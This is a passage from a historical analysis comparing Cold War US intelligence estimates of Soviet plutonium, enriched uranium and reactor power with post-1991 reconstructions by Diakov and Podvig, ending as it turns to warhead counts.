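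The analysts' problem was that they did not know when the first Soviet reactor had started. They thought it was in mid- to late 1947. Adding 31 months to that gives a bomb between about February and July 1950, roughly the earliest date the CIA thought possible. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and the extra three years must have come from other assumptions, such as the supposed shortage of ore.

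### Heavy water and other American yardsticks

Some accounts also attribute the expectation that the Soviets would use heavy water reactors to mirror-imaging, but that explanation fits badly. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material such as graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. The first American production reactors used graphite, so an analyst who assumed that the Soviets would copy them would have correctly predicted graphite.

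The analysts looked for heavy water reactors because their evidence was about heavy water. The Wilson Center describes a 1951 CIA working paper on Soviet heavy water research. The agency knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactor. Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker. The Soviets had let German scientists work on heavy water but had kept them away from plutonium production, so news of the heavy water work was presumably more likely to reach the West.

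The estimates of Soviet uranium ore supplies are a much clearer case of mirror-imaging, because the analysts judged the mines of Saxony by what an American company would find worthwhile. Newer surveys alone would not have corrected their assumption about how much labor and money the Soviet government was willing to spend.

For enrichment, the charge of mirror-imaging is plausible but hard to prove. Anyone who assumed that early Soviet diffusion machines were as efficient as good American ones would have overestimated their output several times over. But in 1954 the agencies averaged several possible Soviet programs, and in 1965 they were still unsure how efficient the Soviet plants were. This suggests that the analysts did not simply assume the plants resembled those at Oak Ridge.

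The clearest overestimate based on American experience was of missiles. The agencies predicted far more Soviet intercontinental missiles for about 1961 than the Soviets built. According to Smith, they had almost no firm information beyond a successful test in 1957, and probably relied mainly on the best American missile experts' opinion of how many missiles could be produced after such a test. In 1945 Groves had also asked American experts what Soviet industry could do, and they had underestimated it. Relying on American experience can therefore lead to errors in either direction, depending on how quickly the experts think the other country can work and how much it wants to build.

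The committee was also more aware of the problem of mirror-imaging than the charge implies. In July 1949 its predecessor assumed that the Soviets, being short of uranium, would leave fuel in their reactors longer than the Americans did. In the 1954 estimate the agencies wrote that Soviet atomic practices in a number of cases "do not follow those of the U.S., the U.K. or Canada". They also credited Soviet scientists with competent independent research.

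By 1958 the CIA was basing some of its conclusions on Soviet figures. According to the Wilson Center, that year's study of Soviet nuclear power found that the country had only two heavy water plants, which together made about 100 tons a year. A Soviet journal had reported that an average heavy water power station would need 100 to 250 tons. Filling one would have taken one to two and a half years of the country's output, so the CIA concluded that the Soviets were not planning a large one soon. It still used American standards to estimate what electricity from Soviet reactors would cost.

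The comparison with Hanford worked well at Tomsk because physics limits how far apart the fuel rods in a graphite reactor can be and fixes, within a few percent, how much plutonium the reactor makes for each unit of heat. American figures were most likely to mislead when analysts used them to estimate things physics does not determine, such as how much poor ore a government will mine or how long it will keep old machines running.

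### Missing data and safe overestimates

Missing data can explain errors in either direction, and a new source can correct them without any change in how analysts think about the other country. The heavy water mistake and the wrong date for the first Soviet reactor were errors of this kind. So was the average value for uranium-235 in 1954, when the agencies admitted that they had too little evidence. In the 1964 centrifuge judgment, the agencies lacked evidence about the factories making the machines, but the Americans' own decision to abandon centrifuges may also have made Soviet centrifuges seem less likely.

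A preference for safe overestimates would have a more consistent effect. Military planners might prefer high estimates because preparing for too many Soviet bombs wastes money, but preparing for too few could lose a war. If that preference had dominated, most of the wrong estimates should have been too high or, for new weapons, given too early a date.

The record Smith gives is much less regular. The agencies expected Soviet jet medium bombers in 1952, two years too early, and missile defenses between 1963 and 1966, at least two years too early. But in 1954 they expected an intercontinental missile in about 1963, with 1960 as the earliest possible date, and the Soviets had one in 1960. Smith chose these examples to defend the estimates against Senator Thomas Dodd, who had complained in August 1969 that the agencies usually underestimated Soviet weapons. He conceded that the more recent forecasts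 of Soviet missile numbers had been much too low.

Cautious wording did not prevent underestimates either. In March 1953 the agencies wrote that the Soviets could test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955, and that it would be unsafe to assume they would not have a workable weapon by then. The Soviets tested one on 12 August 1953. Six days later, before analysis had confirmed the test, the agencies issued another estimate that a test might come at any time.

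The 1949 assumption that the Soviets would leave fuel in their reactors longer is the best candidate for a cautious overestimate in the nuclear estimates. It may have doubled the largest stockpile the committee of the time thought the Soviets could build. The assumption was reasonable for an upper limit, but the limit was still far too low because of the mistake about ore.

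## What Russia disclosed after 1991

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has declared how much plutonium or HEU it made for weapons, so the American estimates cannot be checked against official totals. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, tracks the world's stocks. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, only the American and British figures for weapon material are based on official data.

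The best substitutes for official figures are two reconstructions from 2011. Diakov, in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, estimated that the country had made 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, plus or minus 8. Podvig estimated 1,250 tonnes of 90-percent highly enriched uranium, plus or minus 120. Both worked from partial information that officials, plant veterans and archivists had made public since 1989.

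### Remarks and agreements

In 1989 Soviet officials let an American delegation tour the Kyshtym complex. Cochran and Norris report in *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex* that the visitors asked Evgeni Mikerin, who ran nuclear materials production, how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made for weapons. He replied, "A little bit more than you." They took this to mean just over 100 tonnes.

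Mikerin may have meant all the plutonium the reactors had made or only what was left. Diakov's annual figures add up to about 119 tonnes by the end of 1989. Subtracting waste, manufacturing losses and nuclear tests leaves a little over 100 tonnes, so Mikerin's remark fits Diakov's figures better if it referred to the remaining stock.

In October 1989 a Soviet diplomat told the United Nations that his country was ceasing to produce HEU, though Podvig writes that it had already stopped in 1988. Also that October, the government announced that it would shut all its plutonium reactors by 2000. Neither statement included a quantity, but the HEU announcement helped later researchers choose an end date for their production estimates.

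The first large official figure for Soviet HEU came from a sale to the United States. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in October 1991 that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. According to Bukharin, the two governments agreed on 18 February 1993 that Russia would sell at least 500 tonnes of HEU over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium and sold it as fuel for power stations, completing the program in 2013. Because Russia also kept uranium for its own weapons, the Soviet Union must have made well over 500 tonnes.

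That September, Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, said the 500 tonnes were "somewhere around 40 percent of all reserves" that Russia possessed. This implies reserves of about 1,250 tonnes, the same as Podvig's total, but "around 40" could mean anything from 37.5 to 42.5 percent, or between about 1,330 and 1,180 tonnes. Mikhailov was also describing what Russia still had, while Podvig's total includes uranium that had gone into reactors, tests and waste. By Podvig's figures, that was roughly 55 tonnes by 1993, which would make the sale 42 percent of what remained. The two sources agree reasonably well, although nobody outside the ministry knows exactly what Mikhailov was counting.

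Russia closed its last three plutonium reactors much later than planned because they also heated nearby cities. According to the environmental group Bellona, Russia would not let an accord on closing them by 2000 take effect until it had found other sources of energy. In September 1997 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an agreement to modify the reactors instead. Russia shut the two at Tomsk in 2008 and the one at Krasnoyarsk-26 on 15 April 2010.

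Russia promised not to use the plutonium from these last years in weapons and let the United States monitor it. Even so, IPFM's *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010) gives 18 tonnes for production since 1994, while Diakov gives 15. This disagreement over the most closely monitored Russian plutonium is a reason for some caution about the older figures.

### Archives and plant histories

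According to Diakov, Russia lifted the general secrecy around nuclear weapons work in 1995. Russian editors then published several volumes of formerly secret government papers on the atomic project, which contain some actual production figures. Diakov, citing papers that include a report from Beria to Stalin, writes that the first reactor at Kyshtym made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kilograms in 1949. Output hardly rose in 1949, the reactor's first full year, because water kept leaking into the graphite. The operators stopped the reactor that January to replace the linings of its channels and did not restart it until 26 March.

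The collection ends in 1954, when, by Diakov's count, the reactors had made about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium, less than 1 percent of the eventual total. He and Podvig relied more on memoirs, plant histories and local newspapers for later decades. These sources are useful for dates, but they often give only the relative increase in capacity, such as a doubling or a sixfold rise, and not the capacity itself.

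### Podvig's count of separative work

Podvig first worked out when each enrichment plant opened, expanded and changed its machines, then estimated its capacity between those dates. For Verkh-Neyvinsk, he had to derive much of the early series from ratios in plant histories. The first plant's daily output suggests a capacity of about 10,000 SWU a year. According to the histories, a second plant raised the combined capacity sixfold, capacity grew a hundredfold by the end of 1957 and doubled by 1962, and the first large centrifuge plant added 40 percent.

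An early error in such a chain carries through to later figures unless something corrects it. Podvig had a check on the centrifuge plant's capacity, because the 40 percent figure gives almost the same result as multiplying the reported number of machines by the output of each.

His figures for the four sites, in millions of SWU a year, come to approximately:

| Site | 1963 | 1971 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
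| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1.8 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Tomsk | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Zaozerniy | Starting up | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Angarsk | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.8 |

Adding up the years gives about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987. Podvig then subtracted the work that had gone into other products. The Soviet Union had 36 power reactors of the 440-megawatt type, for example, which had run for a combined 336 years by the end of 1989. Each needed a full load of fuel to start and a third of a load every year after that, or 148 loads in all. At 196,000 SWU a load, they used 29 million SWU. He made similar calculations for other reactors, down to the fuel in icebreakers:

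| Use | Million SWU |
|---|---|
| Power reactors in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland | 67 |
| Exports to Western Europe | 40 |
| Submarines and other ships | 28.5 |
| Research reactors | 0.5 |
| Left for weapon-grade uranium | 264 |

To convert the remaining separative work into kilograms of enriched uranium, Podvig assumed a tails assay of 0.3 percent for diffusion and 0.25 percent for centrifuges, or an average of 0.265 percent weighted by the work each did. With recycled reactor uranium as feed, each kilogram requires about 211 SWU, so 264 million SWU yields 1,250 tonnes.

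Podvig puts the uncertainty in total separative work at about 5 percent, or 20 million SWU. After adding the uncertainty in non-weapon uses, he arrives at 264 million SWU, plus or minus 22 million. That 22 million SWU is equivalent to about 110 tonnes of HEU. He allows another 40 tonnes for uncertainty in the tails assay. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 120 tonnes.

The 5 percent uncertainty may be too low. Bukharin puts the plants' capacity in the late 1980s at about 20 million SWU a year, whereas Podvig's figures imply about 21.5 million in 1985. Bukharin's number is round, so the difference may mean little. But if Podvig's whole series were too high by the same 7 percent, the Soviets would have made about 130 tonnes less HEU than he estimated. The tails assay could also matter more than he allows. His separative work would yield about 1,120 tonnes of HEU at an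 assay of 0.2 percent and 1,430 tonnes at 0.36 percent, the reported extremes, though the plants are unlikely to have all stayed at either extreme for four decades.

The uranium supply provides a partial check on the HEU figure. Making 1,250 tonnes of HEU in this way would take about 280,000 tonnes of recovered uranium. By Diakov's count, the reactors had made 115 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1988. At 420 grams of plutonium per tonne of fuel, about 274,000 tonnes of uranium would have passed through them, which is close to the amount needed.

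Podvig's estimate of 1,250 tonnes excludes naval fuel, most of which was less enriched than weapon-grade uranium. The enrichment work used to make that fuel could have produced another 135 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU. An estimate that includes all Soviet HEU should therefore be about a tenth higher than his.

### Diakov's count of reactor output

Diakov used the same multiplication as the analysts who studied the U-2 photographs. His conversion factor for the later reactors, 0.87 grams, is almost the same as the American one. Unlike them, he had Russian sources for the reactors' power and dates.

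Twelve graphite reactors made nearly all the plutonium:

| Site | Reactor | Thermal power, design and later (MW) | Years | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | A | 100 / 900 | 1948–87 | 6.1 |
| Kyshtym | AV-1 | 300 / 1,200 | 1950–89 | 8.5 |
| Kyshtym | AV-2 | 300 / 1,200 | 1951–90 | 8.4 |
| Kyshtym | AV-3 | 300 / 1,200 | 1952–90 | 7.8 |
| Tomsk | I-1 | 400 / 1,200 | 1955–90 | 8.2 |
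| Tomsk | EI-2 | 400 / 1,200 | 1958–90 | 7.5 |
| Tomsk | ADE-3 | 1,450 / 1,900 | 1961–92 | 14.0 |
| Tomsk | ADE-4 | 1,450 / 1,900 | 1964–2008 | 19.5 |
| Tomsk | ADE-5 | 1,450 / 1,900 | 1965–2008 | 19.1 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | AD | 1,450 / 2,000 | 1958–92 | 15.4 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | ADE-1 | 1,450 / 2,000 | 1961–92 | 14.2 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | ADE-2 | 1,450 / 2,000 | 1964–2010 | 16.3 |

Kyshtym also had a small graphite reactor, four heavy water reactors and a light water reactor, which made mainly tritium and other isotopes. One of the heavy water reactors produced 53 kilograms of plutonium between 1951 and 1953.

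Diakov's list of reactors conflicts with his year-by-year output figures on three dates, and the table follows the output figures. The list gives 1990 as the year ADE-3 closed, but Cochran and Norris found three reactors still operating at Tomsk after the end of that year. The list also gives start dates of 1966 for ADE-5 and 1961 for ADE-2, but the annual figures begin in 1965 for ADE-5 and 1964 for ADE-2, which is consistent with Podvig's dates. These discrepancies affect the total by about a tonne at most.

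The reactors came to run at far more power than they were designed for. In 1949 Kurchatov proposed running the first reactor, built for 100 megawatts, at up to 190 in winter, when the cooling water was colder. From 1954 the operators pumped more water through it and used nitrogen instead of air to protect the hot graphite. They reached about 600 megawatts, but by 1963 the reactor was stopping up to 165 times a month. After an overhaul it ran at 900 megawatts until it closed.

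EI-2, the reactor in the Geneva film, began operating in February 1958 with cooling water passing straight through, because its steam generators and turbines were not ready. In September the operators switched it to a closed circuit to generate electricity. Diakov estimates that it made about 155 kilograms of plutonium a year until 1963.

From 1966 to 1990 the three sites together produced about 4.5 tonnes a year. Diakov's cumulative total was about 6 tonnes at the end of 1960, 39 in 1970, 81 in 1980 and 122 in 1990.

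His largest uncertainties are how quickly the operators raised the power, which could change the total by 5 tonnes, and how high they raised it, which could change it by 6. Uncertain startup times and about 150 serious fuel failures each add less than a tonne of uncertainty. He treats the errors as independent and combines them into a margin of 8 tonnes. If they were all in the same direction, the total would be off by about 12.

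Plutonium output also depends on how much of the time a reactor runs. Diakov's annual figures imply that the three AV reactors at Kyshtym produced about 71 percent of what they could have made at a constant 1,200 megawatts, which is equivalent to an average of about 850 megawatts. A 1992 reconstruction assumed a power of 2,000 megawatts and a running time of 50 percent, for an average of 1,000 megawatts. Its power was much too high and its running time too low. These errors partly offset each other, so its estimate of output was only moderately higher than Diakov's.

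Bukharin's 1996 estimate of 177 tonnes is well outside Diakov's margin of error. Diakov's figure deserves more weight because he could use documents and memoirs that came out after 1996, but the gap shows how much an informed estimate could still change after the Cold War.

### What is left today

Much of the material no longer exists in a form that Russia could put into a weapon. The following balance, in tonnes, uses Diakov's figures for plutonium and Podvig's for HEU:

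| | Plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 145 | 1,250 |
| Lost in processing and manufacture | 12.5 | 10 |
| Used in nuclear tests | 3.9 | 7 |
| Used in production and research reactors | – | 57 |
| Diluted to make other fuel | – | 519 |
| In research assemblies and sunken submarines | 0.6 | – |
| Left | 128 (2010) | About 655 (after the American sale) |

Several of these deductions are rough. Diakov had evidence that reprocessing plants lost 13 percent of their plutonium to waste in the early 1950s and 3 to 5 percent by the mid-1960s. For losses in making warhead parts, he borrowed the American rate of about 5 percent. Podvig had no data on the HEU in Soviet test devices and guessed the amount from the size of the explosions. He kept his margin of 120 tonnes for the remaining stock, though it is 10 percent of Soviet production and 18 percent of the 655 tonnes that remained.

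The latest figures are close to these. IPFM's *Countries* puts Russia's HEU at 680 tonnes at the start of 2024, well within Podvig's range. For the start of 2025, IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that Russia had about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, compared with 38.4 in the United States. The update lists a further 116.1 tonnes of Russian plutonium as unavailable for weapons, but the parts it names add up to 106.1 tonnes, which also fits its world total better. Of the unavailable plutonium, 66.1 tonnes is civilian, mostly from power station fuel, and has no bearing on Soviet weapons production.

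Agreement among recent publications is weak evidence that the numbers are right. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) also gives a stock of 128 tonnes, but it cites Diakov. The *Editors' Note* (2011) in the journal that published Diakov and Podvig explains that both articles grew out of an IPFM report. The editors can fairly say that independent analysts can make consistent estimates where governments stay silent, but repeating an estimate does not confirm it.

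The remaining 40 tonnes is weapon-grade plutonium that Russia has promised not to use in weapons. About 25 tonnes came from the military stock and 15 from the last three reactors. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes under the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Russia's share was to be those 25 tonnes and 9 of the 15. Russia suspended its part in 2016, largely because the United States had unilaterally changed its disposal method, and Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2025.

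The agreement had never been in force. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) explains that Russia ratified it in 2011 but never officially published the ratification law, as required for the law to take effect. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation, he also decreed that the plutonium must not go into weapons. That commitment apparently still stands, although he could revoke it with another decree. The United States ended its own program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry.

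The 1997 agreement on the production reactors apparently remained in force at the start of 2025. It gives the United States the right to monitor the 15 tonnes of plutonium from the last three reactors, but IPFM thinks it unlikely that American inspectors still visit.

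## How far off the estimates of plutonium and enriched uranium were

Diakov's and Podvig's reconstructions let us check the American estimates, though few include a number to compare. Their accuracy varied widely. In 1954 American intelligence estimated the power of the Soviet reactors almost exactly right. Its 1961 forecast of highly enriched uranium (HEU) was about 50 percent too high. In the early 1990s, Western experts thought Russia had less than half the HEU it actually had.

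That last comparison relies on *A view from the top*, the trade journal NUKEM Market Report's interview with the Russian minister Viktor Mikhailov on 9 September 1993. It put the best estimates of Russian HEU "until recently" at 500 to 600 tonnes. The table compares these figures with the reconstructions. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Quantity and date | Kind of estimate | Estimate | Reconstruction | Ratio |
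|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium obtainable from Soviet ore by mid-1957 | Government forecast, 1949 | 0.5–1.0 tonnes, from the nuclear intelligence committee's ore figures | 2.6 tonnes, Diakov | 0.2–0.4 |
| Reactor power, early 1952 to end of 1953 | Government, current | 900–1,200 MW, CIA | 880–1,230 MW, Diakov | About 1.0 |
| Reactor power, 1957 | Government forecast, 1954 | 2,100–2,400 MW, CIA | 2,350 MW for plutonium, about 2,900 MW with tritium, Diakov | 0.7–1.0 |
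| Plutonium made by mid-1961 | Government, current | No figure available | 7.2 tonnes, Diakov | – |
| HEU made by mid-1961 | Government, current | 76 tonnes, *The Soviet Nuclear Program* | About 64 tonnes, Podvig | 1.2 |
| HEU made by mid-1966 | Government forecast, about 1961 | 285 tonnes, *The Soviet Nuclear Program* | About 191 tonnes, Podvig | 1.5 |
| Plutonium made by end of 1983 | Independent, upper bound | 140 ± 25 tonnes, von Hippel and colleagues | 93.5 tonnes, Diakov | 1.5 |
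| HEU stock, 1993 | Outside experts, inventory | 500–600 tonnes, NUKEM Market Report | About 1,195 tonnes, Podvig | 0.4–0.5 |

Several of the reconstructed figures rely on arithmetic that Diakov and Podvig did not do, and their own numbers could still change. Podvig's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2009) divided the Russian stock into amounts that add up to about 950 tonnes of HEU and 145 tonnes of plutonium. Two years later, Podvig put the HEU at 760 tonnes and Diakov put the plutonium at 128 tonnes. Dilution for sale to the United States explains only a small part of the difference in HEU. Differences of 10 or 20 percent in the table may therefore mean little, but a difference of a factor of two is a real error.

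### Reactor power and plutonium

According to Diakov, the Soviets had reactors totaling about 880 megawatts at the start of 1952: 180 in the first reactor at Kyshtym, 300 in each of the next two and 100 in a heavy water reactor. By the end of 1953 they had added another 300-megawatt reactor and a 50-megawatt one for tritium, bringing the total to 1,230. The agencies' range of 900 to 1,200 is so close to these two totals that it may describe growth over the two years rather than a margin of error. The wording of the estimate fits either reading.

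The agencies were also right about when the first production reactor began operating. They wrote in 1954 that it had probably started in 1948 and that its power had become significant by the spring and summer of 1949. It first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and restarted on 26 March 1949 after its long repair.

The estimate contains no figure for plutonium. If the reactors ran 80 percent of the time and made 0.85 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the agencies' range implies 446 to 596 kilograms for 1952 and 1953 together. Diakov's figure is 526 kilograms. The agreement is partly luck, because one reactor made mostly tritium at first, while the others made more plutonium than these assumptions imply.

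For 1957, the agencies' forecast was either about right or as much as 30 percent too low. By Diakov's figures, Soviet plutonium reactors made 746 kilograms that year, which corresponds to an average power of about 2,350 megawatts. Including the tritium reactors brings the total to roughly 2,900 megawatts. The agencies had forecast 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts of "effective" power. That would have produced 652 to 745 kilograms of plutonium if they had already allowed for shutdowns, but only 521 to 596 if they had not.

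About two-thirds of the growth in plutonium output between 1953 and 1957 came from the graphite reactors already at Kyshtym. The operators had raised the power of the first one from about 180 to 600 megawatts. Only one new plutonium reactor, at Tomsk, contributed to the growth. An analyst who counted construction sites would have missed most of this increase.

Working from photographs, analysts made two estimates of the power of the reactor in the 1958 Geneva film, which implied 174 or 422 kilograms of plutonium a year. Diakov's estimate is 155, so the lower figure was about 12 percent too high and the higher one was about 2.7 times his. The discharge line that made the higher figure seem possible was probably there because the reactor ran for its first seven months without recirculating its cooling water.

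Leaving out Krasnoyarsk-26 in about 1961 was a larger error. By Diakov's count, the site had made 1.1 of the 7.2 tonnes of Soviet plutonium by mid-1961, or 15 percent. Its output was growing quickly, and in 1960 it made 30 percent of that year's plutonium, which even a perfect estimate for Kyshtym and Tomsk would have missed.

The 1949 ore calculation contained two errors that partly cancelled out. It assumed 2,500 tons of uranium and a yield of 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton. In the early 1950s the Soviets got only about 170 grams per ton because they removed the fuel sooner. At that rate, they would have needed about 15,000 tons of uranium to make the 2.6 tonnes of plutonium they had by mid-1957. The uranium figure was therefore about six times too low, but the plutonium estimate was only about three to five times too low because the assumed yield was too high.

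### Enriched uranium in 1961 and 1966

Podvig gives no totals for mid-1961 or mid-1966, but they can be worked out from the capacity of each plant. The following figures assume that capacity grew steadily between the dates he gives and that the plants always ran at full capacity:

| Site | Million SWU to mid-1961 | Million SWU from mid-1961 to mid-1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 6.1 | 9.8 |
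| Tomsk | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Angarsk | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Zaozerniy | – | 2.2 |
| Total | 12.7 | 25.4 |

A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 separative work units (SWU) to produce if the feed is recycled reactor uranium and the tails assay is 0.3 percent, Podvig's figure for diffusion. The Soviets could therefore have made about 64 tonnes by mid-1961 and another 127 tonnes in the next five years.

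The timing of the expansions matters a great deal. If every plant had expanded a year later than assumed, the total for mid-1961 would be 46 tonnes. If every plant had expanded a year earlier, it would be 83. The agencies' 76 tonnes is within this range, so their estimate may not have been too high at all. (If they meant 76 tonnes of pure uranium-235, it would correspond to 84 tonnes of 90-percent uranium, just above the range.)

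The agencies' forecast for 1966 was too high under any of these assumptions. Shifting the dates by a year in either direction gives 157 to 227 tonnes, well below the 285 they forecast. Their forecast required an average capacity of 8.4 million SWU a year from mid-1961 to mid-1966, but the plants averaged 5.1 million and did not reach 8.4 million until about 1967. By then much of the growth was coming from centrifuges, which the agencies had not expected.

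### Where the error in enriched uranium came from

No published document shows how the agencies calculated the 76 tonnes, so their error can't be divided exactly between its causes. But it is possible to work out how much each one could have contributed:

| Cause | Effect on the mid-1961 total | Effect on the mid-1966 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Up to 15 percent either way | The same for existing plants, more for planned ones |
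| Plant efficiency | Up to 2.7 times too high at Verkh-Neyvinsk | Up to 1.8 times too high there after modernization |
| Tails assay | 15 percent too low to 8 percent too high | The same |
| Missed centrifuges | Almost none | 3 to 7 percent too low |
| Running time | 10 percent too low if analysts assumed 90 percent and the plants never stopped | The same |
| Pace of expansion | None | About 58 tonnes too high |

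Plant efficiency had by far the largest potential effect. If Verkh-Neyvinsk used 910 megawatts from mid-1957 to mid-1961 and needed 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would have made about 64 tonnes. Podvig's capacity figures imply that it made about 24. The agencies probably did not assume that efficiency, because it would have left only 12 of the 76 tonnes they estimated for earlier years and for the plants at Tomsk and Angarsk. Either they assumed much less efficient machines or another large error offset this one.

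Bukharin reports that the agencies were still unsure of the plants' efficiency in 1965, so the accuracy of the 1961 figure was probably partly luck.

The forecast for 1966 was about 94 tonnes too high. Of this, 12 tonnes came from overestimating the starting total. If the agencies overestimated later production by the same proportion, that adds another 24 tonnes. The remaining 58 would then come from expecting the plants to expand too quickly. Leaving out the centrifuges made the overestimate slightly smaller, because they could have made 6 to 13 tonnes by mid-1966, depending on whether Podvig's or Bukharin's dates are right.

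Running time mattered much less for enrichment than for reactors, because diffusion plants run day and night. Podvig notes that earlier researchers subtracted about 3 percent for production losses. He did not, because nobody knows the plants' capacity that accurately.

### The krypton estimates

Von Hippel and colleagues' calculations can be checked at six dates. The table gives cumulative plutonium in tonnes:

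| Date | Krypton estimate | Diakov's total | Within the stated range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1955 | −1 ± 2 | 1.4 | No, just above |
| Mid-1958 | 0 ± 8 | 3.4 | Yes |
| End of 1964 | 29 ± 13 | 15.1 | No, just below |
| Mid-1972 | 53 ± 21 | 44.8 | Yes |
| End of 1980 | 119 ± 20 | 81.0 | No |
| End of 1983 | 138 ± 24 | 93.5 | No |

Only two of the six ranges contain Diakov's total, but von Hippel and colleagues had warned that their method would give too high a figure. The method overestimated American plutonium by about a fifth. Reducing the Soviet figures in the same proportion brings five of the six ranges into agreement with Diakov, though the last two only barely agree.

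The gap widened after 1972. From mid-1972 to the end of 1983, the estimate based on krypton was 7.4 tonnes of plutonium a year, plus or minus 2.8, while Diakov's figures average 4.2. One likely reason is the reprocessing of fuel from other reactors. Podvig writes that a plant at Kyshtym called RT-1 was recovering uranium from naval and research reactor fuel by 1981, and Diakov writes that it also reprocesses fuel from power stations. Von Hippel and colleagues, however, cited an American government contractor's report that the Soviet Union had no commercial-size plant for reprocessing power reactor fuel.

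Tritium reactors explain less, because their krypton would have added only about 4 tonnes to the plutonium estimate by the end of 1983 if they ran 70 percent of the time. Naval fuel could have added more. Podvig estimates that Soviet and Russian ships had received fuel containing 138 tonnes of uranium-235 by 2010. If a third of that uranium split, as von Hippel and colleagues estimated for American naval fuel, and the Soviets had reprocessed a quarter of the fuel by the end of 1983, the krypton released would have added about 10 tonnes to the estimate.

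But von Hippel and colleagues were right that the Soviet Union had not cut back its plutonium production by the end of 1983, according to Diakov's figures.

### The surprise of 1993

Mikhailov told NUKEM Market Report that the 500 tonnes for sale were 30 to 40 percent of Russia's HEU, which implies a stock of 1,250 to 1,670 tonnes. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, summarizing a New York Times report, described the stock as more than twice as large as commonly believed. The two accounts agree on how far the stock exceeded expectations, but both rely on Mikhailov, and neither shows what American intelligence believed.

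The outside experts' estimate of 500 to 600 tonnes was surprisingly low. Von Hippel and colleagues had calculated that the United States made the equivalent of about 745 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium before it stopped in 1964, and the Soviets kept producing for another 24 years.

Overlooking centrifuges could explain the whole error. By Podvig's count, diffusion machines did only about 120 million SWU of Soviet enrichment work, enough for 600 tonnes. But the match with the estimates may be a coincidence, because the Soviet plants could have made 500 to 600 tonnes in total by about 1973. Experts who knew about the centrifuges but thought military production had ended in the early 1970s would have reached a similar figure.

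Extending the government's 1961 forecast would have given a much better estimate. If the Soviets had made 285 tonnes by mid-1966 and then continued at the forecast rate of 42 tonnes a year, they would have made about 1,190 tonnes by the end of 1987. That is only 5 percent below Podvig's total, even though the forecast predicted that the plants would expand earlier than they did and left out centrifuges.

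### Ranges and direction

American intelligence seems to have estimated plutonium better than HEU, but the evidence is limited. Its figures for reactor power were good, and its 1957 reactor forecast was closer than its 1966 HEU forecast. However, there is no government plutonium total to compare with the 76 tonnes of HEU, and the agencies disagreed about plutonium in about 1961. Among outside estimates, the krypton-based plutonium figure was 50 percent too high, and the HEU figure was more than 50 percent too low.

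The government's estimates were about right or too low for plutonium and reactor power, but too high for HEU. The outsiders overestimated plutonium and underestimated HEU. A general tendency to exaggerate Soviet strength would not produce this pattern.

It is harder to judge whether the government's stated ranges were wide enough. The 1952–53 range for reactor power fits the reconstruction almost perfectly. The 1957 range contains the reconstructed power only if the agencies were not counting tritium reactors. The HEU totals for 1961 and 1966, which most needed a range, were published without one.

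Bukharin's article on Soviet secrecy is the closest thing to a published audit of the estimates. He concludes that the precise score of the intelligence contest "is unlikely ever to be established". He considers the uncertainty about diffusion plant efficiency a serious gap, and the failure to detect the centrifuges perhaps a more important one. The table supports him on efficiency, because that uncertainty could have distorted the HEU estimate more than anything else. But up to 1966, the centrifuges affected the total much less than the pace of diffusion plant expansion did.

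His judgment about centrifuges fits the following decades better. About four-fifths of Soviet enrichment work and two-thirds of the plutonium made by 1990 came after 1970. Few American totals for those years are public, and the latest American estimate that Bukharin cites dates from May 1965. Without later totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies eventually counted the centrifuges or were also surprised in 1993.

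## From fissile material to warhead counts

Military planners wanted to know how many warheads the Soviet Union had, and a figure in tonnes did not tell them. To get from one to the other, analysts had to estimate how much of the material was available for weapons and how much each weapon contained:

warheads = (material produced − losses − material in process − reserves) ÷ kilograms per warhead.

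Losses include waste from reprocessing and machining, and material used in tests. Material in process includes fuel still cooling after leaving the reactor and unfinished warhead parts. Material in process matters most when production is new and growing. If plutonium took six months to go from reactor to warhead, about 370 kilograms would have been in process in 1957, or 14 percent of all the plutonium the Soviets had made by the middle of that year. In 1986, six months' output was about 2 percent of the total.

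The number of warheads also depends on how designers combine the two materials. Suppose a country has 600 kilograms of plutonium and 3,000 kilograms of HEU. If a plutonium weapon takes 6 kilograms and a uranium weapon takes 25, the country can build 100 plutonium weapons and 120 uranium weapons. If it can also make composite weapons with 3 kilograms of plutonium and 6 of HEU each, it can build 200 of those and 72 uranium weapons, which raises the total from 220 to 272 with the same material.

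### Evidence from fallout

The United States could not directly measure the plutonium in a Soviet warhead, but while the Soviets tested in the atmosphere, American aircraft could collect debris from the explosions. The debris contains fission products and plutonium or uranium that did not split. The ratio of the two gives the weapon's efficiency, and a small sample is enough to measure it. Other instruments, such as seismometers, can provide the yield.

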